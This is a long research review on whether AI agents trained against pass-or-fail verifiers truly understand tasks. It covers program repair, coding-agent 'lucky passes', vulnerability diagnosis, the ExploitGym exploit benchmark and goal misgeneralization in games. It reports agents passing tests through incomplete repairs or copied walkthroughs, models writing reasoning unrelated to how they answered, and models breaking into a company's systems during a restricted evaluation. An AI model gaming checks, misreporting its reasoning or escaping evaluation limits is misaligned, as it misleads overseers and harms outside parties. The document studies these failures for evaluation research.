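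Changing the mechanism is probably the most informative of the five tests, because an agent that relies on memory or surface cues will tend to repeat the old response. Researchers can apply it to CTF challenges by altering them, but they have to limit the number of attempts. A blind searcher with unlimited tries also adapts to a new mechanism, by failing until something passes. An agent that understands changes course after inspecting the target, or after one or two failures, rather than after hundreds. The number of attempts also matters on a related target. If the payroll guesser needs only three tries on the invoicing program, something has carried over, but it could be just a habit of trying leap years first, which would be useless for a fault in the tax tables.

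### What experts do differently

In *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices* (1981), Chi, Feltovich and Glaser asked eight doctoral students in physics and eight undergraduates who had recently taken a mechanics course to sort 24 textbook problems by how they would solve them, without solving any. The undergraduates mostly grouped problems by the objects they mentioned, such as slopes or springs. The doctoral students grouped them by the principle they would use to solve them, so they might put a spring problem with a slope problem because both can be solved using conservation of energy.

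Chi, Feltovich and Glaser then wrote new problems in which the objects and the principles varied independently, and again found that more experienced participants tended to sort by principle. The tests for changed surfaces and changed mechanisms need a similar design. The experiments were small, the "experts" in the sorting task were still students, and sorting a problem is not the same as solving it. Still, the results suggest why experts transfer what they know. Someone who classifies a problem as one about conservation of energy will think of the right method even when the next problem has no slope or spring.

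Experts in computer security often have to work out what a program does without its original source code, a job called reverse engineering. For *An Observational Investigation of Reverse Engineers' Processes* (2020), Votipka, Rabin and colleagues interviewed and observed 16 reverse engineers. They describe three phases. Reverse engineers first get an overview of the program, then scan particular parts for clues to what they do, and finally run focused experiments to check specific hypotheses. They mostly read the program without running it until the last phase, when they mostly run it. Their mental picture of the program becomes more concrete with each phase, and they use experience to judge which parts deserve attention. The study does not compare this process with how beginners work, so it is weaker evidence of what makes experts successful than the physics experiments are.

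Experts also use trial and error, but they learn more from each trial. Suppose a program worked in January and fails in June, after 64 changes to its code. A programmer who undoes and retests the changes one at a time will need about 32 tries on average. Another assumes that a single change introduced the fault and that it has been there ever since, so she tests the version halfway between January and June. A pass means the fault came later and a failure means it came earlier, so either result rules out 32 of the 64 changes. By continuing to halve the remaining changes, she finds the faulty one in six tests. Both programmers get only a pass or fail from the verifier, but the second has a small model of how the failure arose, so she can use each result to rule out changes she hasn't tested individually.

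Her model has very little detail, and a standard software tool can run the procedure automatically. The procedure finds the change but not what is wrong with it, so somebody still has to read the code. Security researchers likewise run fuzzers, and use their knowledge to choose what to test and to work out what a crash means. An agent that guesses, reruns tests and calls on automated tools is doing what experts do, so its use of these methods is not evidence against understanding.

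Results alone are not much evidence of understanding either. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025), Lin, Jones and colleagues had ten professionals and several AI agents search the same university network of about 8,000 machines for vulnerabilities. Their own agent, ARTEMIS, came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. It reported nine genuine vulnerabilities, and 82% of its reports were valid. Some existing agents did worse than most of the professionals. The agents were good at systematic checking and at pursuing many leads at once, but they raised more false alarms than the professionals and had trouble with graphical interfaces.

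The models in that comparison date from 2025, so the ranking is a poor guide to how agents and professionals compare now. It also remains hard to interpret, because an agent that can check many machines in parallel may find more flaws than an expert while understanding each flaw less well. The false alarms suggest this, since understanding flaws includes recognising what is not a flaw, but they could equally reflect a lower threshold for reporting. To distinguish between these explanations, the experimenters would have had to change the machines and see which searchers noticed.

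### The sceptic's argument

A sceptic can argue as follows that training against a verifier gives no assurance of understanding.

1. The verifier rewards an attempt for its outcome only.
2. Many methods that involve no model of the mechanism lead to the same outcome.
3. Training reinforces whatever passes and has no preference between methods that pass equally often.
4. So training against a verifier need not produce a model of the mechanism.

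The argument is sound, but it shows only that training need not produce a model. A sceptic who wants to conclude that a particular agent did not learn one has to test that agent to find out which method it learned.

The first premise is true of a pass-or-fail verifier almost by definition. The fuzzer that produced a JPEG is an example of the second, and mathematics has subtler ones. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) compares two ways of testing whether a number is prime. The Miller–Rabin test makes random choices and uses well-known facts about remainders, while the AKS algorithm makes none and relies on deeper results about polynomials. A verifier that checked only the answers would hardly ever distinguish them, because the random test's chance of error can be made arbitrarily small.

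The third premise leaves out where the methods come from. Training can reinforce only what the model tries, which depends on the base model. If pretraining has already given the model a rough idea of how calendars work, repairs that use that idea may be among the first to pass, even though the verifier scores them no higher than any other repair that passes.

The second premise becomes weaker as the tasks become more varied. If the payroll tests cover one employee for one year, a table of twelve monthly amounts will pass them without a calendar rule. For 1,000 employees over 50 years, the table would need 600,000 entries, while the leap-year rule would still take only a few lines. A system that has to succeed on all of these cases, including ones it has not seen, can hardly rely on memory and needs the rule or something equivalent. This is the natural reply to the sceptic, and it has been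 proved in a simplified setting.

### The world-model theorem

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) defines a world model for an environment with a finite number of states. In each state s the agent chooses an action a, and the environment moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). The world model is a set of estimates of all these probabilities, with a limit on the error. With accurate estimates, one could simulate the environment and plan for any goal in it.

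A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching one state eventually and then another at the next step, or a choice between such sequences. Richens and colleagues give the example of a maintenance robot that can either repair a machine through a series of actions or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth n of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. The theorem applies to an agent whose chance of achieving any goal up to depth n is at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent. If δ is 0.1 and the best possible agent would achieve a goal half the time, the agent must achieve it at least 45% of the time.

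From the choices of such an agent, and without looking inside it, one can calculate an estimate P̂ of each probability P, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The proof works by making the agent bet. Suppose the robot has a lever that works 70% of the time. Its goal is to win a bet on ten pulls, and its first action commits it to betting that the lever will work either at most k times or more than k times. When k is 6, "more than six" is the better bet, with a 65% chance of winning. When k is 7, "at most seven" is better, with a 62% chance. An ideal agent therefore switches bets between k = 6 and k = 7, and an observer who sees the switch can infer that the lever works between about 65% and 74% of the time. More pulls narrow this range. The agent could not choose well for every k unless its choices depended on the lever's reliability, so that information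 must be somewhere in the agent.

Under the formula, if an event has a probability of 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.24 for goals of depth 11 and about 0.07 for goals of depth 101. An agent that often fails can still be informative. If, for every goal up to depth 1,001, it is only a tenth as likely to succeed as the best agent, the error for the same event is again at most about 0.07.

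The formula is much looser for rare events. If an event has a probability of 0.01, δ is 0.1 and the depth is 101, the permitted error is about 0.015, so an agent could treat the event as impossible and still be within the limit. Richens and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. It matters for software because faults often show up only in rare circumstances, as the payroll fault did.

Richens and colleagues also tried the method on agents that don't meet the theorem's conditions. They generated a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, and trained agents on records of random behaviour in it. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about any of them. The method still recovered a world model with a low average error from the agents' choices, and the error shrank as the agents became able to handle deeper goals. This result is encouraging, although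 an environment with 20 states is tiny compared with any real program.

A second theorem in the same paper supports the sceptic. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent's goals must be met immediately after its first action, even a perfect agent need not contain any information about how likely each result is. It only has to know which action is best. The reply to the sceptic therefore depends on goals with several steps, and an agent that only reacts to its present situation can succeed without a world model.

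The main theorem also assumes that the agent sees the whole state of its environment and makes no random choices, but language-model agents see only part of their environment and choose their words partly at random. Cifuentes removes both assumptions, but the limits become looser and δ must be below one half. This is because an agent that chose between the two bets by tossing a coin would always be at least half as likely to succeed as the best agent, yet its choices would contain no information about the lever. Cifuentes also shows that, for agents that make no random choices, far fewer kinds of goal are enough, since each goal needs to offer only two alternatives.

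In the version for partly hidden environments, the goals concern the true state of the world, so an agent can achieve one without being able to tell that it has. Cifuentes concedes that if goals concerned only what the agent observes, it could be optimal without knowing the underlying world. An agent could likewise satisfy a partial verifier without understanding what the verifier leaves unchecked. Cifuentes also notes that his proof sets no time limit, so an agent can achieve the goals by choosing its first action well and then wandering at random. The result might not hold if agents were penalized for slowness.

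Even where the theorem applies, it shows only that the agent's behaviour contains the information. Richens and colleagues state that they have not shown that the agent uses a world model to plan, and that they make no deeper claim about what it knows. An observer can work out the lever's reliability by offering the robot a long series of bets, but the robot might be unable to report that reliability or use it for anything except such bets. The tests for reuse and for a correct account would still be needed.

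The theorem's goals also differ from those in most training with verifiers, because the theorem is about a great many goals in one environment. A CTF challenge sets one final goal on one target, and the next challenge usually has a different target, so an agent trained on a thousand challenges has pursued much the same goal in a thousand environments.

An agent needs more knowledge to succeed across changed environments than to succeed in one. Richens and colleagues combine their theorem with a 2024 result by Richens and Everitt, which shows that an agent able to adapt to a large enough set of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of it. Suppose an agent's world contains only air pressure and a barometer. To plan for any goal there, the agent needs to know how likely each pair of values is after each action, but not whether the pressure moves the barometer or the barometer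 moves the pressure. If somebody then jams the barometer, the agent needs to know which moves which, or it will expect the pressure to stop changing too. An agent could therefore be perfect at every goal in one program and still be wrong about what would happen after a change to the code.

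## Passing the check without understanding the target

Software that repairs other software was passing tests for the wrong reasons long before language models could program. GenProg, the best-known tool of this kind, searched for a repair by deleting lines of the faulty program or copying in lines from elsewhere in it, and kept the versions that did best on the tests. In 2012 its developers reported repairs for 55 of 105 real bugs. Zichao Qi, Fan Long, Sara Achour and Martin Rinard re-examined those repairs in 2015 and found correct ones for only two of the bugs.

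Most of the repairs had the same effect as deleting part of the program. If the payroll program crashed every 29 February, removing the code that handles that day could stop the crash, and the result would pass a test that checks only for crashes. The testing was also faulty, and most of the reported repairs gave wrong outputs even on the test inputs. Qi and colleagues then built a tool that could only delete functionality, and it produced at least as many correct repairs as GenProg.

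Researchers call this problem overfitting, because the repair fits the tests used to select it but fails elsewhere. Some later tools reduced it by changing what the search tried first. Prophet, which Long and Rinard presented in 2016, learned from human programmers' repairs what a correct repair tends to look like, and tested the candidates most likely to be correct first. A language model has far more knowledge of this sort. But the tests are no stricter, so a wrong repair can still pass if the model proposes it.

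### Lucky passes

Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026) examined in *AgentLens* how coding agents arrive at passing repairs. They ran eight models in the same harness on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems from open-source projects, and scored 1,136 passing runs on 47 tasks.

Their software labels each step of a run as exploring, editing, checking or bookkeeping. It then merges other successful runs on the same task into a branching map and compares the run with it. A run can earn up to 100 points: 25 for covering the closest route on the map, 25 for moving forward instead of going in circles, 30 for going through the same stages in a similar order, 10 for a further measure of overlap, and 10 for passing. A passing run that scores below 47 is a "lucky pass".

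By this measure 122 of the passing runs, or 10.7%, were lucky. Sahoo and colleagues sorted them into five kinds.

| Kind of lucky pass | Runs | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 42 | Made repeated, poorly organised attempts until one passed |
| Incomplete repair | 41 | Fixed part of the problem, which was enough for weak tests |
| Minimal and unverified | 19 | Made a quick change and did not check it |
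| Divergent but valid | 15 | Solved the problem by an unusual route |
| Excessive exploration | 5 | Wandered through the code for a long time |

The incomplete repairs most resemble GenProg's, and they make up only 3.6% of all passing runs. That is a great improvement on GenProg, but the two figures are hard to compare because Qi and colleagues judged whether each patch was correct, whereas AgentLens categorizes runs using automatic signals, such as how much of the expected editing a run covered. AgentLens can therefore miss a wrong repair if the agent followed an orderly process to reach it.

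The brute-force runs resemble the payroll guesser. Each episode of blind retries, in which an agent repeated much the same action after a failure, wasted an average of 11.4 steps in the lucky runs, compared with 2.7 in the best runs.

The total of 10.7% deserves some caution. The cutoff of 47 comes from a pilot study, where it best separated passes from failures on a slightly different score. A lucky pass is thus roughly a success that looks like a failure, but the resemblance is loose, since a random passing run outscores a random failing one only about 77% of the time on the pilot's score. The 15 divergent runs also meet the definition of a lucky pass but don't seem to be lucky, and without them the share falls to 9.4%.

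The short, unverified runs are harder to interpret. Sahoo and colleagues attribute them to overconfidence, but an expert who sees at once that the payroll program lacks a leap-year rule might also add it and stop without testing it. Claude Opus 4.6 produced a disproportionate number of these runs, and 18.7% of its passes were lucky, compared with 0.5% for the older Opus 4.5. These results don't establish that the newer model understood less, because AgentLens measures how tidily an agent works, which is only loosely connected with being able to predict what a change would do.

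### Correct verdicts with the wrong cause

Another approach is to ask for the agent's reasons and check them. In *Beyond True or False*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked language models whether code was vulnerable and what the root cause was. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly called a function vulnerable but blamed the wrong line and praised the faulty one as good practice. A developer who followed its report would have left the real flaw in place.

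The main experiment tested ten models on 114 known vulnerabilities, each in its original and patched form, for a total of 228 samples. The models were Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1-8B, Llama 3.2-3B, GPT-3.5, DeepSeek-V3, Claude Sonnet 4, QwQ-32B, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. Each model received every sample twice, once with no hint and once with the type of flaw to look for. GPT-5 then compared the cause the model gave with a reference diagnosis that human experts had verified.

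Of 2,394 correct verdicts, 725 (30.3%) came with a wrong cause. The share was 34.6% without the hint and 26.1% with it. Human experts checked 400 of GPT-5's judgements and found errors in 9% of the "wrong cause" judgements and 1.5% of the "right cause" ones. If the same error rates hold among the correct verdicts, the true share is about 29%, so the judge's errors have little effect on the result.

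The models' poor accuracy matters more. Only 2,394 of their 4,560 verdicts (52.5%) were correct, and guessing would have produced about 50% because half the samples were vulnerable. Many of the correct verdicts must therefore have been lucky, and a lucky verdict seldom comes with the right explanation. Llama 3.1-8B is an extreme case. Without the hint, it flagged over 80% of the vulnerable samples, which a model can do by flagging nearly everything, but it flagged them for the right reason less than 10% of the time.

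The models are also old. GPT-3.5 dates from 2022, and even Grok 4 came out in July 2025. They had to answer from the code and its context, whereas a current agent could run the program to check its answer. The 30.3% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often today's agents are right for the wrong reason. It is better evidence that counting correct verdicts can hide a lot of wrong reasoning, at least when a task allows only two answers.

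Lu and colleagues also changed the surface of the code while leaving its flaws intact. They took 100 small test programs, removed comments and names that gave away the answer, then renamed variables, added code that does nothing and made other such changes. They scored the models' reasoning out of 100, combining the share of flaws each model correctly explained with the share of its alarms that were sound. Without the hint, the average score fell from 53.5 on the original programs to 26.8 on the altered ones. With the hint, it fell from 62.0 to 47.5.

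Someone who understood the flaws would have lost little. The models lost more, though not everything, and the stronger ones kept a good deal of their score when they had a hint about what to look for. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 96 to 80 with the hint, and from 69 to 23 without it. It seems to have been able to recognise a flaw in unfamiliar code when given the hint, and to have relied much more on surface cues without it.

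### Another way to the flag

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of exploit development that distinguishes success by the intended route from success by any route. It uses 898 real vulnerabilities that developers have since patched. Of these, 520 are in ordinary programs and libraries, 185 are in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome, and 193 are in the kernel at the core of Linux. The agent receives the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, but not the patch. It must turn the flaw into an exploit that runs code without permission and retrieves a flag.

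To pass the check, a model must capture the flag, and a second agent must judge from the record of the run that the exploit used the vulnerability in the task. In the baseline experiments, each model had one attempt of up to two hours at each task, with standard security defences switched off.

| Model | Flags captured | Through the intended flaw | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 69% |
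| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 57% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 83% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 42% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 12 | 67% |
| GLM-5.1 | 11 | 4 | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9 | 7 | 78% |

The seven models captured 575 flags, 206 of them (36%) without using the flaw in the task. This could mean that capturing a flag is a loose check of whether an agent can exploit that flaw. If an agent gets in through a different flaw, a company learns little about how dangerous the original one is. Real software often has several flaws, and some are easier to exploit than the one in the task. The programs are also old versions, so an agent may already know of other flaws in them.

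An agent that exploits a flaw other than the intended one may instead understand the target more broadly than the task required. Wang, Schiller and colleagues inspected runs by hand and found evidence for this. Most often, the agent noticed a more powerful flaw nearby while analysing the intended one, and switched to it. More rarely, it decided that the intended flaw was unusable and looked for another part of the program to attack, by reading the source code or, in a few runs, by fuzzing.

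A good human analyst would notice a better flaw while studying a worse one, and this is hard to do without following the code, so the second reading is probably right in those runs. But an agent can capture the same flag by remembering a published vulnerability in an old version, and the judge puts both cases in the same category. The share of intended routes therefore doesn't measure understanding. It doesn't track the models' overall strength either, since GPT-5.4 has a much higher share than GPT-5.5 but captured less than a third as many flags.

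Using the intended flaw does not prove understanding either, because the judge examines which flaw the agent used, not whether it could predict what a change would do. Wang, Schiller and colleagues' reruns of the successful tasks with standard defences switched on give some idea of that. Mythos Preview succeeded on 45 of its 157 tasks, GPT-5.5 on 21 of its 120, GPT-5.4 on 3 of its 54, and the other four models on none. An agent that merely repeated an exploit for an undefended program would usually fail here, so the 45 successes are better evidence of understanding than the original 157. The failures are less informative, because the defences often stop people who understand the flaw very well.

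Both models had the same verifier and six hours per task. Opus 4.6 reached about 15 successes in the first half hour and then made almost no progress, while Mythos Preview was still adding successes well after two hours. Heelan expects computing power to produce exploits, but this seems to hold only for a model that can use the extra time.

Several features of the experiment limit comparisons between models. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, confirm the counts for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 and explain that their employer, Anthropic, ran those trials. They describe the prompts as identical for all models, whereas Wang, Schiller and colleagues mention an additional instruction file for Mythos Preview. Opus 4.7 scored below its predecessor partly because it often judged a flaw unusable and gave up early. Some of the flaws may really be unusable,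 and not every task has a known solution. All the runs together, including the six-hour ones, solved 239 of the 898 tasks.

In an audit of 58 runs, a judge based on GPT-5.5 agreed with human experts every time. A judge based on Opus 4.6 agreed on 56 and wrongly accepted an unrelated flaw in the other two. Only the Opus judge scored the trials that Anthropic ran. At its error rate in the audit, it would have wrongly counted about five of Mythos Preview's successes as using the intended flaw, which is too few to change the overall result.

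Newer models do considerably better. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports success rates on ExploitGym of 42.4% for GPT-6 Astra, 30.4% for Claude Mythos 5.1, 30.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 28.4% for Claude Mythos 5 and 22.0% for Claude Opus 5. Mythos Preview's 157 successes come to 17.5%, but it had a two-hour limit, while OpenAI removed even the six-hour limit for its own models. OpenAI says its models are fast enough that this made little difference. The benchmark has also changed. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1 describes a version with 869 tasks, and in Anthropic's own tests the model being evaluated also judges whether it used the intended flaw. This removes the need for a separate judge, but any blind spot the model has about a flaw is then likely to affect both the exploit and the verdict.

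### Answers from outside the task

An agent can also pass by finding a leaked or published answer. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body within NIST, found that agents sometimes did this in security and programming evaluations, for example by finding a walkthrough of the challenge they were supposed to solve.

An agent that copies a published solution will pass whether or not it could have found the flaw itself, so its pass doesn't help predict how it would do on a company's private system, for which nobody has published a solution. The pass does reflect some skill in finding the right document, which human experts also do all the time. Removing the copied passes doesn't fully fix the score, because the evaluators still don't know how many of those tasks the agent would have solved unaided, and they may have missed some copies.

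ExploitGym has some protection against this. It generates each flag afresh, so a leaked flag is useless, and the judge is supposed to reject a run that reproduces a known public exploit. Complete solutions to most of the tasks are also not widely available. Blocking internet access helps too, if the models can't get around the block. Decipher's *Inside ExploitGym* (2026) reports that OpenAI was testing models on this benchmark, with limited internet access, when the models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026.

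Isolating a model doesn't remove what it learned in training. OpenAI acknowledged concerns that exposure to old vulnerabilities might have affected its results, so it tested its models on 20 flaws in V8 from June to August 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored 39.0%, compared with 100% on the older ExploitBench tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5%, or 11.5% with looser limits on run length, compared with 78.5% on the older tasks.

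The drop can't all be attributed to memory, because the new test counts only full control of the program, and some of its flaws may not allow that. Astra's 39% is good evidence of skill because published solutions can explain little of it, and the model found and used two previously unknown flaws during the test. How much of the older 100% came from memory remains unknown.

### Counting only correct reasoning

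If correct answers can come from bad reasoning, one remedy is to count only answers whose reasoning is also correct. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a measure, CoT-Pass@K. It is the chance that at least one of K attempts has both a correct answer and a correct chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning that a model writes before its answer.

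Wen and colleagues use CoT-Pass@K to defend RLVR against the charge that it only makes a base model's existing solutions more frequent. The base model often scores higher on ordinary pass@k when k is large. Wen and colleagues reply that a base model given many attempts will reach some correct answers through faulty reasoning, and that pass@k counts those answers as successes. They compared a 32-billion-parameter model before and after RLVR on mathematics problems. An eight-billion-parameter model judged the reasoning, and they checked its reliability by hand. The trained model scored higher on CoT-Pass@K at every K up to 1,024.

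They also offer a proof that training should have this effect, even though the verifier never looks at the reasoning. Let p be the share of attempts with correct reasoning. Let α be the chance that correct reasoning leads to a correct answer, and β the chance that incorrect reasoning does. The average reward is then pα + (1 − p)β. If σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, GRPO's average advantages in a large group are

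with correct reasoning: (1 − p)(α − β) / σ

with incorrect reasoning: −p(α − β) / σ.

As long as α is greater than β, correct reasoning has a positive average advantage and incorrect reasoning a negative one, so training makes correct reasoning more likely on average. Suppose p is 0.3, α is 0.9 and β is 0.2. Of 100 attempts, 27 pass with correct reasoning and 14 with incorrect reasoning. The average reward is 0.41 and σ is about 0.49, so the average advantage is about +1.0 for correct reasoning and −0.43 for incorrect reasoning.

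This is a good answer to the claim that rewarding outcomes can never favour sound methods, but it doesn't rebut the sceptic's argument, which is about methods that pass equally often. In the digit-replacement task, the check covered only the last pair, so the shortcut passed whenever the full rule did. In that case α equals β, and both advantages disappear. Whether correct reasoning passes more often therefore depends on the verifier as much as on the model.

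The proof also averages over all incorrect reasoning. In the example, most wrong methods fail, but one shortcut might pass 80% of the time. Its average advantage would be (0.8 − 0.41) / 0.49, or about +0.8, and training would reinforce it along with the correct reasoning. Training can therefore improve a model's reasoning overall while making the model rely more on a faulty shortcut.

The experimental result depends on the judge. A judge that sometimes accepts faulty reasoning would help the base model at large K, because 1,024 attempts give it many chances to make a mistake. Errors of that kind would make the trained model's lead more impressive. It would be more worrying if the judge rejected sound reasoning. Wen and colleagues require reasoning to be complete as well as accurate, so the judge may mark down a base model that writes tersely and skips steps it has in some sense worked out.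 Part of what RLVR improved would then be how fully the model writes out its reasoning.

Even a perfect judge could assess only the text, and the text may not be what produced the answer. A model can reach an answer by recognising the problem and then write out a plausible derivation, like a student who has seen the answer key. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra can solve problems with fewer written steps than its predecessor and has more control over what it writes on simpler tasks, although it still seems to struggle to hide the reasoning that complex tasks need. Written reasoning is therefore likely to be a better guide to how a model reached its answer on hard problems, where it has to write out steps to get there.

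The same doubt applies to the vulnerability verdicts. A model that named the wrong cause may have responded to the right feature of the code but explained its verdict badly, like the lock-picker who opens locks by feel. Because the verdicts were so close to chance, luck is the more likely explanation in most cases, but a stronger model could well detect more than it can describe.

Training can also reward the form of the reasoning directly. Lu and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter model to write its analysis as a network of steps, each citing the earlier steps it depends on, and rewarded it for completing the network as well as for reaching the right conclusion. It scored 78.9 for reasoning when told the type of flaw, slightly above Claude Sonnet 4.5's 76.1. But the model was trained on 8,157 worked examples before the reinforcement learning, so the reward alone doesn't explain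 the score. A chain of steps can also be complete and reach the right conclusion while containing a false intermediate step.

Experimenters can test whether a model uses its written reasoning by changing a number halfway through a derivation and letting the model continue. A model that depends on the text should carry the error forward or detect and correct it. A model that ignores the change and gives the original answer probably reached it some other way. Experimenters can also change the problem instead of the reasoning, so that one step no longer holds. If the model understands the problem, its derivation and answer should change together.

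## Agents that learn from wins alone in games

When a language model solves a problem, it is hard to tell how much of the solution it worked out and how much it remembered from its training text. The agents in this section mostly avoid this difficulty because they start with random weights, see no human text or example games, and learn only from the rewards they earn by playing. Their designers supply a few things, such as a method of looking ahead, but don't explain how to play well.

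### Levels the agent has not seen

An agent that always plays the same levels can score well by memorizing them. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced a simple game, CoinRun, to measure how much agents do this. The agent starts at the far left of a level and tries to get past monsters and other obstacles to a coin at the far right, which is its only reward. A program generates the levels, so the supply is practically unlimited.

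Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and one agent on a new level every time. Each agent trained for 256 million steps, then played new levels from the same generator with no further training. The agents with the larger of two standard networks scored as follows.

| Levels in training | Training levels solved | New levels solved |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4% | 66.6% |
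| 500 | 99.2% | 80.3% |
| 1,000 | 97.7% | 84.8% |
| 4,000 | 97.7% | 95.9% |
| 16,000 | 98.0% | 97.8% |
| Unlimited | 98.1% | 98.3% |

The agent trained on 100 levels had the highest training score but failed on a third of the new levels. It solved the other two thirds, so it had learned something general, though some of those levels were easy. Training on more levels helped the larger network more than the smaller one. The two networks did equally well on new levels after training on 100, but the smaller one reached only 87.6% after training on 16,000.

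In a harder version of CoinRun, with coins scattered over many platforms, agents seem to rely less on memorizing and more on general skill as the number of training levels grows. Agents trained on 100 levels scored 14.0 on those levels and 2.2 on new ones. With 1,600 levels, the training score fell to 10.4 and the score on new levels rose to 8.9. With unlimited levels, both scores were about 16. The training score probably fell at 1,600 levels because there were too many to memorize well but too few to teach the full skill. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that a larger set also works as a curriculum, in which skills learned on some levels help with others.

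*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) extended the experiment to 16 games, a collection called Procgen. Agents had to train on as many as 10,000 levels before they performed as well on new levels as on familiar ones. In another experiment, agents played the levels in a fixed order and returned to the first level whenever they failed. Most became competent at the early levels, but a test with levels in random order showed that they had learned almost nothing about the games in general.

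In all these tests, the new levels came from the same generator as the training levels, so the agents showed transfer only to levels of the same kind. *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (2018) reports that agents trained on generated levels can overfit to the generator. An agent may therefore do well on thousands of new levels and still depend on a feature those levels share.

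### Moving the coin

The coin is at the right-hand end of every CoinRun level, so an agent that heads for the coin earns the same reward as one that simply heads right. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on such levels and then moved the coin to random places. The agents still avoided obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralization*, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

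A count of successes can hide the problem. In *CoinRun* (2023), which repeats the test, the agent collected the coin in 59.1% of levels. But the coin often lies on the way to the end, and a baseline agent collected it in 55.5%. The small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at staying alive.

Nothing in the agent's training favoured the coin over the end of the level, so it would be unfair to call its choice a mistake. A human player would probably go for the coin, but only because coins are valuable in other games. Langosco and colleagues found that separating the two goals in just 2% of training levels, by putting the coin in a random place, greatly improved the result. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent whose training coins appeared anywhere in the last fifth of the level went on to collect coins anywhere in the level.

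In other games, agents needed more varied training. When Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in mazes with a piece of cheese in the top right corner, it learned to go to that corner. Spreading the cheese over a larger region helped, but the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large. Another agent, trained to find a yellow line in a maze, chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. A third earned rewards for opening chests, each of which needed a key, in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. When keys outnumbered chests, it took detours to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, though half the keys were useless.

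Two parts of one agent can learn different things from the same rewards. The CoinRun agents had one part that chose actions and another that estimated future reward, and training used the estimates to improve the choices. The estimates were highest next to the wall at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was there. Langosco and colleagues then made the wall passable. If the agent had been seeking the wall, it should have stopped there, but it ran through the wall all 114 times it got there.

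These agents had a usable grasp of how to get through a level, and this transferred, but they had not learned what the reward depended on. In Woodward's terms, they could not answer the question of what would happen to the reward if someone moved the coin.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess entirely by playing against itself and became much stronger than any human. According to *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, many human chess concepts can be predicted accurately from the activity inside its network, although it never saw a human game. The network therefore contains information about these concepts, but AlphaZero doesn't necessarily use it to choose moves.

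Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that humans did not already have. They treated a concept as a direction in the network's internal activity. To find one, they compared AlphaZero's preferred line of play from a given position with worse lines it had considered, then calculated a direction in which the preferred line scored higher at every step.

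Most directions found this way are useless or already familiar, so Schut and colleagues filtered them twice. They first tested whether an earlier version of AlphaZero could learn each concept. They used a version that agreed with the final version's move in fewer than a fifth of the positions that illustrated the concept, trained it on some of these positions, and tested it on others. This step removed 97.6% of the candidates. The second filter removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, keeping those that patterns from AlphaZero's games described better than patterns from human games.

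Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn the surviving concepts. Each attempted puzzles on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and attempted new puzzles on the same ones. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
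| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% to 47%. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and did worse on two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero moved it two squares further along the same diagonal, which invited Black to chase it away with a pawn, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. This seemingly wasteful detour drew a pawn move that weakened the defence of Black's king, so several moves later White could give up the queen for two lesser pieces and stand better. The same sacrifice would lose without the pawn move, a detail the grandmaster had not thought important.

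The human results are promising but not conclusive. A puzzle counted as solved if the grandmaster chose AlphaZero's move, and each person had only about a dozen puzzles per round. No comparison group studied ordinary positions from AlphaZero's games. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the grandmasters may simply have learned to look for stranger moves, though they think players this strong already do that. In the experiment with student programs, students that studied a concept's positions improved much more on new examples of it than students that studied random positions. This comparison is better evidence that AlphaZero had learned ideas that apply to more than one position.

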